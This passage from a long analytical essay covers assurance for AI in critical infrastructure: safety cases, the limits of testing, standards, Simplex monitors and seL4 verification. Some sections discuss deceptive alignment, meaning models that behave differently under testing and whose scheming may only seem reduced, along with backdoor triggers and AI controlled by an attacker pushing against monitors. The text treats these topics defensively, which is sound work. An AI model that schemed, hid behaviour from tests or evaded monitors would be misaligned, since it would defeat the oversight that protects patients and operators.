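This is the argument from common-mode failure. No individual hospital has a reason to make it, because each faces the same odds whether or not the others use the same tool. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar problem among AI developers, where a company that slows down to secure its models bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. Someone responsible for all 200 hospitals has to consider the total. Americans for Responsible Innovation used roughly this reasoning when it proposed that the US government designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. A single attack on the AI stack could have cascading effects across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, argues that the possible extent of such failures is not well understood,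 and wants the infrastructure beneath AI to be stress-tested before a real failure occurs.

Whether to approve the shared tool depends partly on how one weighs deaths in a disaster against other deaths. A regulator who counts every death equally will approve it, but one who considers each death in a disaster that kills 20,000 people more than four times as bad as a death on an ordinary ward will refuse. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The shared tool would do badly under such a rule, since a 0.5% chance of disaster each month comes to about 26% over five years, although 20,000 deaths would fall short of the survey's definition of a catastrophe.

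Some of the extra weight that people give to disasters corrects the estimate of expected loss. Ambulances can take patients from one failed hospital to the next, but not when 200 fail together, so the toll at each would probably exceed 100. If it reached 400, the expected loss would equal the benefit, and the case for the tool would disappear even without any special aversion to catastrophe. A shared tool also attracts more capable attackers, because one success gains them so much. But a single large supplier may be able to afford much better security than 200 small ones. If the estimate includes all this and a regulator still refuses a tool with a clear expected benefit, the regulator is choosing to let some patients die to avoid a rarer and larger loss. That choice is defensible, but the regulator should make it openly.

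The other difficulty is the assumed 0.5% monthly chance of a successful attack. With these figures, the tool is worth using as long as that chance stays below 2%, but a hospital would rarely know whether it does. Suppose half of the hospital's advisers put the chance at 0.1% and the other half at 5%, and the hospital has no reason to trust either group more. The expected loss depends on the plain average of the two estimates, 2.55%, which gives 2.55 expected deaths a month against two averted, so the tool does more harm than good. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from the higher estimate. If the hospital instead settled on a figure in between, such as 0.7%, it would wrongly go ahead.

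A delay is worth more in this situation if the hospital uses it to investigate. Suppose three months of investigation would show which advisers are right. If the hospital started using the tool at once and continued for two years, it could expect the tool to cause about 13 more deaths than it prevented. If it investigated first, and used the tool for the remaining 21 months only if the lower figure proved correct, it could expect to save about 20 people. If the hospital already knew that the chance was 0.5%, it would learn nothing from the investigation, and the three-month delay would result in 4.5 more deaths.

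Real investigations seldom produce such a clear answer, but the hospital may not need one. If a separate safeguard cut an attack's death toll from 100 to 10, the expected loss would be 0.5 deaths a month even at the advisers' higher estimate, and the hospital could start without settling the argument.

### Whether protection can wait

Suppose next that engineers could cut the monthly chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.1% with six months of work. A hospital that waits for them loses nine lives the tool would have saved. If it could install the improvement while using the tool, it would lose those lives for no benefit. Waiting would make sense only if an early start ruled out the improvement, and even then the hospital would need almost two years of safer use to make up the loss. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on the claim that adding protection later is more expensive or impossible.

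Pendleton and colleagues make the most developed case for that claim in a paper the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026 after a year of research. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with a deluge of cyber threats ever since. AI is following the same pattern, they argue, with higher stakes. As models develop and operators build them into infrastructure, reversing course or fixing problems will become difficult and prohibitively expensive, so they expect the choices operators make now to matter for a long time.

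Two of the paper's observations help explain why changes would become harder to make once people depend on AI. First, a company that no longer employs people who can do a job by hand has to recruit and train them before it can withdraw the AI. Second, the dependence is mutual, because AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. In a large blackout, the tool operators use to restore power might itself lose power. An engineer can plan for this much more easily before anyone relies on the tool.

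Despite all this, Pendleton and his co-authors urge resilience now rather than a halt. They think AI's current momentum is strong enough to withstand extra protective measures, but that the time to add them is limited. So they accept most of the fifth premise but reject the conclusion people draw from it.

The comparison with the 1990s can also support the case against waiting. Utilities gained a great deal from going online, and they did add firewalls, monitoring and separate networks later, at a price. If they had waited for a secure internet, they would still be waiting. An engineer in 1995 also would not have known what defenses to build, since today's ransomware gangs did not exist. Security designed before anyone uses a system can protect against the wrong attacks. The history does support the narrower claim that utilities would have done better to separate their control systems from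 their office networks before connecting either to the internet. They could have done that and still gone online.

The premise is true of some protections and false of others. A hospital can change passwords, install patches and tighten an agent's permissions at any time, and it can do some of this well only after seeing how staff use the tool. Chips, however, take years to replace. OpenMined observes that most infrastructure operators lack the money or people to train their own models, so when tests reveal a problem in a commercial model, they can only add a fix afterward. But this is often true before deployment too, so a power company would not gain the ability to redesign the model by waiting. OpenMined, which promotes its own privacy technology as part of the answer, wants security built in from the start and does not consider the complexity of these systems a reason to limit adoption.

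Some protections do have to come first, because using the AI makes them harder to obtain. Lee advises companies to document what depends on AI and to keep the ability to operate without it. He worries about supplier failure as well as attacks, since he expects a market correction at some point and asks what would happen to a plant if its AI supplier disappeared overnight. A buyer's power to demand continuity commitments is greatest before it signs the contract. Monitoring has to start before the first incident, because investigators can't examine events that nobody recorded. A waterworks also can't easily rehire operators who knew how to run the pumps by hand, though it can still change a password in the tool's second year.

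## What evidence can justify deployment, and what testing cannot show

Even if a hospital keeps its nurses practised at setting doses by hand, installs monitoring and negotiates a good contract, it still has to decide whether its AI is safe enough to switch on. Its managers can't observe safety directly, so someone has to explain why the test results, suppliers' documents and opinions of the hospital's own engineers justify going ahead.

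### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case, like the one for the drug pump, is one kind of assurance case. Others argue that a system is secure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, and evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones that people can check separately.

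Suppose a hospital claims that its AI dosing assistant can't give a patient more than the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, even if an attacker controls the model. It could support the claim like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every order from the assistant passes through a separate limiter | Wiring diagrams and an engineer's inspection |
| The limiter blocks any dose above the patient's maximum | Tests at every dose setting |
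| Nobody can change the limiter over the network | Inspection of its connections, and a failed break-in by hired testers |

If all three supporting claims are true, the main claim seems to follow, whatever the model does. But a critic might ask where the limiter gets the patient's maximum. If it calculates the maximum from the patient's weight in the same records system that the assistant can edit, an attacker could raise the limit by increasing the recorded weight. The hospital's conclusion would then be false even though all its test results were accurate. Writing out the argument makes this kind of gap easier to find.

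Some AI developers offer evidence for a safety claim without explaining why that evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a published template that does this for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Bloomfield and Rushby also require developers to show that any part of a system that nobody asked for does no harm, which is especially hard to show for AI. Their example is a program that needs only a few trigonometric functions but installs a whole mathematical library. A general-purpose language model consists almost entirely of such extras. If a hospital uses one for help with doses, the extras include its ability to write computer code and imitate a doctor's prose.

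British regulators introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators set goals and operators had to show how they would meet them, because detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing industry. Offshore oil and the railways adopted the method after fatal accidents in the late 1980s. Builders of high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

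### Grades of rigour

The amount of evidence a safety case needs depends on what could go wrong. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers assess a hazard, work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk, and choose the matching level. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates. For equipment that works continuously, SIL 1 means one dangerous failure per 100,000 to 1 million hours, and SIL 4 means one per 100 million to 1 billion hours. Separate bands cover equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system.

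Aviation grades software by the worst that could happen if it failed. Its five design assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Software at a higher level must be developed and checked more rigorously.

In both schemes, the link between effort and result is weak. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the recommended practices for a given SIL proves about a finished system. They had earlier described aviation's approach as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called that a caricature. Airliners' excellent safety record comes from decades of flying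 as well as from certification.

In *AI-DAL*, Cox (2024) proposes adapting the aviation levels to AI security. Level A would cover AI whose failure could physically harm people or cause upheaval such as financial collapse. Level B would cover serious economic, social or emotional harm and the failure of mission-critical systems, while level D would cover only inconvenience to users. An organisation would choose the level based only on the consequences of total failure. This is an advantage because it avoids estimating the likelihood of an attack, which nobody can do well.

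The proposal is less useful for telling critical missions apart, because a pump that could injure one patient and a controller that could black out a country would both be at level A. Cox also leaves open which protections each level should require, so a hospital that assigned its tool to level A still wouldn't know which ones to use. Demanding too much also has risks. Cox cites estimates that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, and worries that hasty requirements would encourage companies to game the system. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) outline another scheme in *AI Security Assurance*, with levels from basic to high assurance, but they describe it as conceptual and have not yet tried it on real systems.

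### How much testing a claim needs

A number such as one failure in 10,000 looks like something a hospital could simply test. Suppose the dosing assistant makes a dangerous error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it completes n test cases without a dangerous error is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true probability is below p, testers need so many clean cases that a system with an error rate of p would have no more than a 5% chance of producing them:

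(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 cases without a failure. The same reasoning works for continuous operation if hours replace cases. The table applies it to the highest failure rate each SIL allows.

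| Level | Continuous use: failure rate must be below | Failure-free running needed | Occasional use: failure rate must be below | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 1 in 10 demands | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years | 1 in 100 demands | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 |

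Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years of failure-free running to demonstrate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same limit using a different argument. An observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing should expect only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though the standard also recognises that such testing can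 hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These totals assume that no test case fails. If one of the hospital's cases fails and the system is left unchanged, the requirement for a failure rate of one in 10,000 rises from about 30,000 cases to about 47,000. If the developer fixes the fault, the count should start again, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, as Littlewood and Strigini warn. An update to the model raises the same problem.

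Finding and fixing faults also gets steadily less productive, because the faults that cause frequent errors turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, it took nearly 12 times as much testing to make the average time between failures almost four times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

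Testing is much better at supporting modest claims. Suppose doctors make a dangerous dosing error in one case in 200. About 600 test cases without such an error would show with 95% confidence that the assistant does better. A tool that errs once in 1,000 cases would have only a 55% chance of completing all 600 without an error, so a sensible hospital would run more cases and allow a few errors. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that surgical robots could reduce risk without being extremely reliable, because human surgeons fail fairly often.

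Even a modest claim applies only to conditions like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini had no way of using tests from one setting to predict reliability in another, so results from a city hospital may be a poor guide to reliability in a rural clinic with older patients. Computers have since made large tests easy to run, and a hospital could run 30,000 past cases through a model overnight. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought this had shifted the doubt to whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer.

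Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft makers, who can't rely on testing alone, start with a design whose workings they understand almost completely. Suppose this makes engineers 95% confident that the software has no dangerous faults. A long run without failure then supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. The maker also doesn't have to justify confidence in the software for the aircraft's whole working life on the first day. If a small new fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure can be enough to begin, and that year's experience helps justify the next.

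AI may not qualify for this shortcut. Nobody can inspect billions of learned weights and explain why the model will never recommend a fatal dose, so the initial 95% confidence has no comparable basis. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about such confidence even for ordinary software. If a development method has succeeded in all its first ten projects, and we know nothing else about it, their formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will not succeed.

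### When an attacker chooses the input

The discussion so far has assumed that the system receives inputs by chance. Let D(x) be the share of cases in an ordinary month that have input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all inputs. Random testing estimates this sum by drawing cases from D. An attacker instead picks an x for which f(x) is 1, so the failure probability for that attacker's requests is 100%.

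Suppose the assistant recommends a lethal dose for one input in a million. A test with 30,000 random cases has about a 97% chance of missing the fault, and even a test with a million cases would miss it 37% of the time. At 1,000 requests a day, the hospital would trigger the fault by accident about once in three years, but someone who knew the input could trigger it whenever they wanted.

If the fault were ten times rarer, accidents would be too, but an attacker would only need to search for longer. How much longer depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can practise on a private copy of the model can learn from each attempt, whereas random testers learn nothing about where to look next. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in the training data already knows the trigger and doesn't have to search.

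Random testing is still useful, because patients also need protection from everyday errors. But if a hospital's safety case uses a figure such as one in 10,000 for accidents, it can't use the same figure for attacks. For attacks, it would need something like the chance that an attacker with given skills, access and time finds a dangerous input, and nobody has a dependable way to measure that.

The evidence weakens further if a model behaves differently during testing. Machines can do this without intentions of their own. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled their emissions only then. AI researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training and testing but acts on other aims later. If a model could tell tests from real work and behaved differently in each, 30,000 test cases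 without a failure would be compatible with any failure rate in the hospital.

Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used a training technique to reduce scheming (the covert pursuit of such aims) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer could accept the remainder as residual risk. But those percentages come from tests, so the drop could also have occurred because the model had become better at recognising tests. It helps to use tests that closely resemble real work and to check a sample of the model's answers after deployment.

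### Evidence beyond random tests

In red-teaming, skilled people or AI systems attack a product to find its weaknesses. This tests a product against adversaries much better than random testing does, because red-teamers choose their inputs as adversaries do. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this team did not find a way in with the time and tools it had. A report is therefore of little use unless it states the time and tools available, and RAND's five categories of attacker are a convenient way to describe them.

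A failed attack also becomes weaker evidence of security as attackers improve. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network withstood one OpenAI model but not its successors, so the earlier result was out of date within months. A hospital should therefore give its red-team results an expiry date.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including the ones an attacker would choose. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce mistakes, but not the risk of a mismatch. For instance, a proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there, and the Rowhammer attack makes that assumption false. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle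 with large neural networks. For now, engineers can prove much more about a small limiter than about the model whose doses it checks.

Process audits check whether a developer reviewed its code, vetted its suppliers and trained its staff. These practices probably prevent many faults, and an auditor can confirm them without understanding the model. As the dispute over SILs shows, such audits are weak evidence for any particular failure rate. But an audit can reveal that a developer doesn't know where its training data came from, which may be reason enough not to buy the system.

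Field experience is excellent evidence about common accidents but can mislead about rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that America's Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Field experience is weaker still as evidence of security, because five years without an attack on a hospital pump do not show that the pump could withstand one. It is more informative if the hospital records failed intrusions, because the hospital can then tell whether its defences worked or nobody tried.

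Some security evidence can only come after deployment. In June, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that no fixed set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. According to NIST, the result supports a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. A hospital that tested a tool thoroughly before approving it, but did not monitor and update it afterwards, would not meet that standard.

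Independent evaluation mainly makes the other kinds of evidence more credible. A vendor's own testers may stop looking for faults once the product passes. Outsiders have less reason to stop, but they depend on the vendor for access and may test a different version from the one the hospital uses.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps less than it might seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record followed by a long run without failure increases confidence, but not dramatically. Different kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. If the red team and the statistical testers both used the full-size model and the hospital runs a compressed one, both teams' reassuring results may be irrelevant.

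The dosing assistant's safety case is fairly strong despite all this, because it depends little on the model. The hospital can inspect the limiter, test it at every setting and perhaps prove that its program is correct, then use ordinary trials to show that the assistant makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. For a tool without a limiter, such as one that judges whether a missile launch is real, the safety case would have to rest almost entirely on evidence about the model itself, which is the hardest evidence to get.

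### Safety cases built for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches based on this difference. In what they call the dependability perspective, developers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can understand. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to gain confidence in the AI itself by training, analysing and testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the first approach but accept that many systems need some of both. For example, a self-driving car's emergency brake needs to recognise pedestrians, and it too usually relies on machine learning to do so.

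Habli and colleagues propose the BIG argument, which combines the separate arguments about an AI system into one case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects technical claims to the setting where people use the system, and a grounded case ties them to established safety practice, such as hazard analysis. The case has four parts, which cover ethics, the whole system, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model.

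One of their examples is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors know that giving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, is dangerous when a patient's pressure is already high. Developers can penalise the model during training for recommending this. The safety case should let a reader trace the clinical hazard to the training penalty, and then to the evidence that the penalty worked.

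That connection is missing when a hospital relies on a developer's general safety case. The developer may have good evidence that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon, but that evidence is almost no use for judging whether the model is safe to use in decisions about vasopressors. According to Habli and colleagues, recent safety cases for the most advanced models focus on such dangerous capabilities in isolation from any particular place of use.

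Feakins and colleagues make a harsher criticism of these "alignment safety cases", which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included in their safety frameworks. They argue that such cases take their name from safety engineering but leave out much of its method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, they write, not because the test planes didn't crash. Developers of AI models, by contrast, tend to finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe because they found none. In the critics' own outline, the evidence begins before training and continues until the developer retires the model.

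The criticism is persuasive for critical missions, because the testing calculation shows how little a clean test result can prove. But a fuller record may not solve the problem, because aircraft engineers can explain how a design decision makes an engine safer, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Ibrahim Habli worked on both papers, so they do not come from independent groups.

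### Paperwork and wishful thinking

A safety case is usually written by the people who want to use or sell the system. They choose the claims, collect the evidence and decide when the argument is good enough. Habli and colleagues report that the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how safety cases can degenerate into bureaucracy. Feakins and colleagues discuss criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence.

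Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt has described what safety engineers already call "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision someone has already made. Their account of the ideal is fair, but it doesn't answer the worry about incentives. A company under pressure to launch will tend to produce paper safety, and a hospital's purchasing department may struggle to tell it from a proper safety case.

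Supporters of safety cases cannot point to strong evidence that they reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Plain checklists have little evidence behind them either. The better argument for safety cases is that they put the reasoning in writing, so outsiders can challenge it.

That benefit exists only if someone does attack it. Some AI researchers have suggested that regulators also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that people originally devised risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. Neither point shows that using both would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves want assurance cases to undergo "dialectical examination", in which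 people argue against them. For a system that faces deliberate attackers, it seems wise to pay someone outside the company to write the strongest case against using it, and to show the regulator this alongside the safety case.

### Standards for AI security

A hospital can start with EN 304 223 instead of writing its own security requirements. The European standards body ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for AI across its whole life cycle. Standards bodies from more than 30 European countries took part in approving it. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

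The ETSI standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers shall test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and the organisation that deploys a system shall test it again before deployment. Developers shall also publish digital fingerprints of model components and record where public training data came from, because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

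Some of the standard's most relevant points for a critical mission are only recommendations: using independent security testers, being able to restore the system to a known good state, and repeating security testing after a major update. A company could therefore meet the standard without having an outsider test its product's security.

The ETSI standard also has no pass mark or graded levels, so the same baseline applies to a shop's chatbot and a hospital's dosing assistant. The organisation using the AI chooses its protections based on their cost and its own tolerance for risk, although in a hospital it is the patients who would be hurt. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with the controls in place. The standard is a reasonable minimum for a purchasing contract, but a hospital that used it as its entire safety case would still have to explain why the remaining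 risk was acceptable.

The American equivalent is unfinished. NIST publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is preparing "overlays" that select and adapt them for different uses of AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, scheduled the first two drafts for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and the completion of the series for 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper and that outline. The main change was the new name, adopted because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

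NIST plans to cover predictive AI first, such as the tools that calculate patients' risk scores, then generative AI, and finally agents. On 9 November, however, as part of its work on terminology, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and the defences available to them. Comments are open until 18 December. A utility that wants to try an agent before 2027 can therefore use the draft to list the attacks it should worry about, but will have to decide for itself which protections are enough.

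## Designs that limit the harm a compromised AI can do

A utility that doesn't know which protections are enough can assume that its AI will at some point be wrong or under an attacker's control, and limit what the AI can do across the whole plant, as the limiter restricted the hospital's painkiller doses. This design keeps the AI out of the trusted computing base, along with the chips, serving software and training data that only the AI uses. The utility would still like these to be secure, but it can switch the AI on before they are. It does have to be very sure of the parts that enforce the limit.

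### A monitor with a fallback

Blocking a bad command is often enough for a drug order, because a nurse can sort it out. It isn't enough for a machine that needs a new command every few seconds. Engineers handle such machines with the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, such as an AI, with a simple fallback controller and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor repeats the same steps on a fixed cycle:

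1. It receives the AI's command and reads the state of the plant from the sensors.
2. It calculates the worst state the plant could reach if the AI stayed in charge until the next check and the fallback then took over.
3. If that state is within safe limits, it passes the command on. If not, it hands control to the fallback immediately.

Suppose an AI controls the flow of a corrosive chemical into a tank at a waterworks. The tank overflows at 500 cm, and with the valve fully open the level rises by 3 cm a minute. The monitor checks every two minutes. The fallback only closes the valve. This takes four minutes, and the inflow falls steadily during that time, averaging half the full rate.

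| What the monitor must allow for | Calculation | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the level sensor | | 2 cm |
| Rise before the next check | 2 minutes × 3 cm | 6 cm |
| Rise while the valve closes | 4 minutes × 1.5 cm | 6 cm |
| Total | | 14 cm |

The monitor therefore hands over control whenever the sensor reads more than 486 cm. In the worst case, when the sensor reads exactly 486, the true level is 488. It then rises to 494 by the next check and to 500, the brim of the tank, by the time the valve has closed.

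This calculation assumes the worst command the AI could give, so it holds however the AI works, even if an attacker picks the command. The AI can still use 97% of the tank. A slower fallback would leave it less freedom. If the valve took 40 minutes to close, for example, the monitor would have to hand control to the fallback at 432 cm.

The switching rule for a tank takes a few lines of arithmetic, but *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the rule as the hardest part of the design for most machines. In the self-driving cars it studies, the monitor calculates every position the car could reach in the next moments. The fallback takes over if any of those positions overlaps with an obstacle or with a position another vehicle could reach. The monitor has to finish this calculation before the next check is due.

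The fallback can be much simpler than the AI because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't have to do the same job. The waterworks' AI might time deliveries to save money, while the fallback only has to prevent a spill.

In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. *GURU* (2026) lists flight control and spacecraft among its uses, and ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using a related method on an experimental F-16 fighter jet. This method adjusts unsafe commands instead of switching controllers.

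An aircraft can't close a valve and wait, so its fallback controller has to be able to fly it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a disagreement about how to make such a fallback trustworthy. Some engineers thoroughly verify the fallback, monitor and switch in advance. Others allow an unverified fallback but have it keep producing escape plans, which the system checks during operation. If the next plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that this second design is safe even when both controllers are neural networks that sometimes give unsafe commands. Their case studies included preventing collisions within groups of F-16s. Safety then depends on the program that checks the plans, so an attacker must not be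 able to alter that program or the stored plan.

A monitor may keep a plant safe but not keep it running. Someone who controls the AI can push the tank towards its limit whenever they like and force a handover to the fallback. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, the fallback then stays in control forever. The paper proposes retraining the AI on its mistake and later giving it back control. That makes sense after an ordinary error, but after an attack the staff should first find out how the intruder got in. If the service is essential, the fallback has to be good enough to run it for weeks.

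The monitor also has to be independent of the AI, so that a single fault can't disable both, which engineers call a common-mode failure. *GURU* reports that the main common-mode concern in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. The AI and the monitor shouldn't share a server or an administrator's password. The AI's own confidence score can't serve as the monitor, because such scores become less reliable when conditions differ from those in training, which is when the plant most needs a check.

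### What a monitor cannot protect

The calculation for the tank assumes that the sensor is wrong by at most 2 cm. An attacker who can forge its readings can make the monitor register 300 cm while the chemical overflows. The waterworks could guard against this with a mechanical float switch wired directly to the valve, or by comparing the level with a separate meter on the inlet pipe. It could also use equipment that lets data leave the control network but not enter it. Cameras are harder to check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft that use cameras to land, finds that methods for monitoring machine learning come from separate research communities and each covers only part of the risk.

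Someone must also define "safe" in terms the monitor can measure. A tank's safe limit is its brim, but a safe dose of insulin depends on what the patient has just eaten, and both too much and too little are dangerous. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a model of an artificial pancreas, where the monitor can at least measure blood sugar, but a hospital has no comparable number for deciding whether a patient should go home.

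Even a good limit can be too narrow. A limiter that checks each dose separately would allow 20 individually safe doses in an hour, even if the total were harmful. It has to keep a running total where the AI can't reset it.

Advice to a person has no safe region. If a compromised AI wrongly tells a radiologist that a scan is clear, no reading goes out of range to make a valve close. The hospital can have the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the AI's, or have a second doctor reread a sample of scans. These measures help, but they rely on people noticing a plausible mistake, so they give no guarantee like the one for the tank. Much of the AI in hospitals today is advisory, so this design is more useful for machinery than for most of medicine.

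### What a proof can add

The monitor is a program, and it often shares a computer with less trustworthy software. The operating system's kernel, the part that controls memory and the processor, has to keep the two apart. An ordinary kernel contains millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any of them might let an intruder get from the other software into the monitor. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks every step.

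The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) calls it the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof that its code does what the specification requires. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes how the proof connects an abstract specification to a more detailed, executable one, and that one to the C program. At each layer, the seL4 team proved that the more detailed version does only what the version above it allows, so anything they prove about the abstract specification also holds for the program.

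Later work extended the proofs to the compiled code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. It also covered access control, which determines what each program may access, and the flow of information between programs. If a waterworks ran its AI and its monitor on seL4, configured to keep them apart, an attacker who took over the AI could not use a bug in the kernel's proved code to alter the monitor.

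The guarantee depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes, and Rowhammer shows that it may not. The original proof also assumed that the start-up code was correct. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel, so a monitor programmed with the wrong limit would still enforce that limit. If an engineer gave the AI permission to write to the monitor's memory, the kernel would allow it, and the monitor could no longer be relied on to limit the AI.

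DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this kind of separation on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in the 2010s. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional attackers were given control of one compartment, which ran ordinary Linux software for the camera, and tried to reach the rest of the computer. They could crash their own compartment but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. The trial involved only one team and one aircraft, and no machine learning, but it tested the right situation because the attackers began with control of one compartment, as they would if they had compromised an AI running there.

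The original seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and the proof at about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of program. Adding one feature took about a person-year of re-proving. The same paper cites a study suggesting that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Few makers of hospital pumps or water controllers could afford this much labor, least of all for software they have to patch every month.

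### Whether AI is making proofs cheaper

AI can now write much of the proof. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* showed language models failing on a typical theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker. In April, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reported that its author used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the same author several months by hand.

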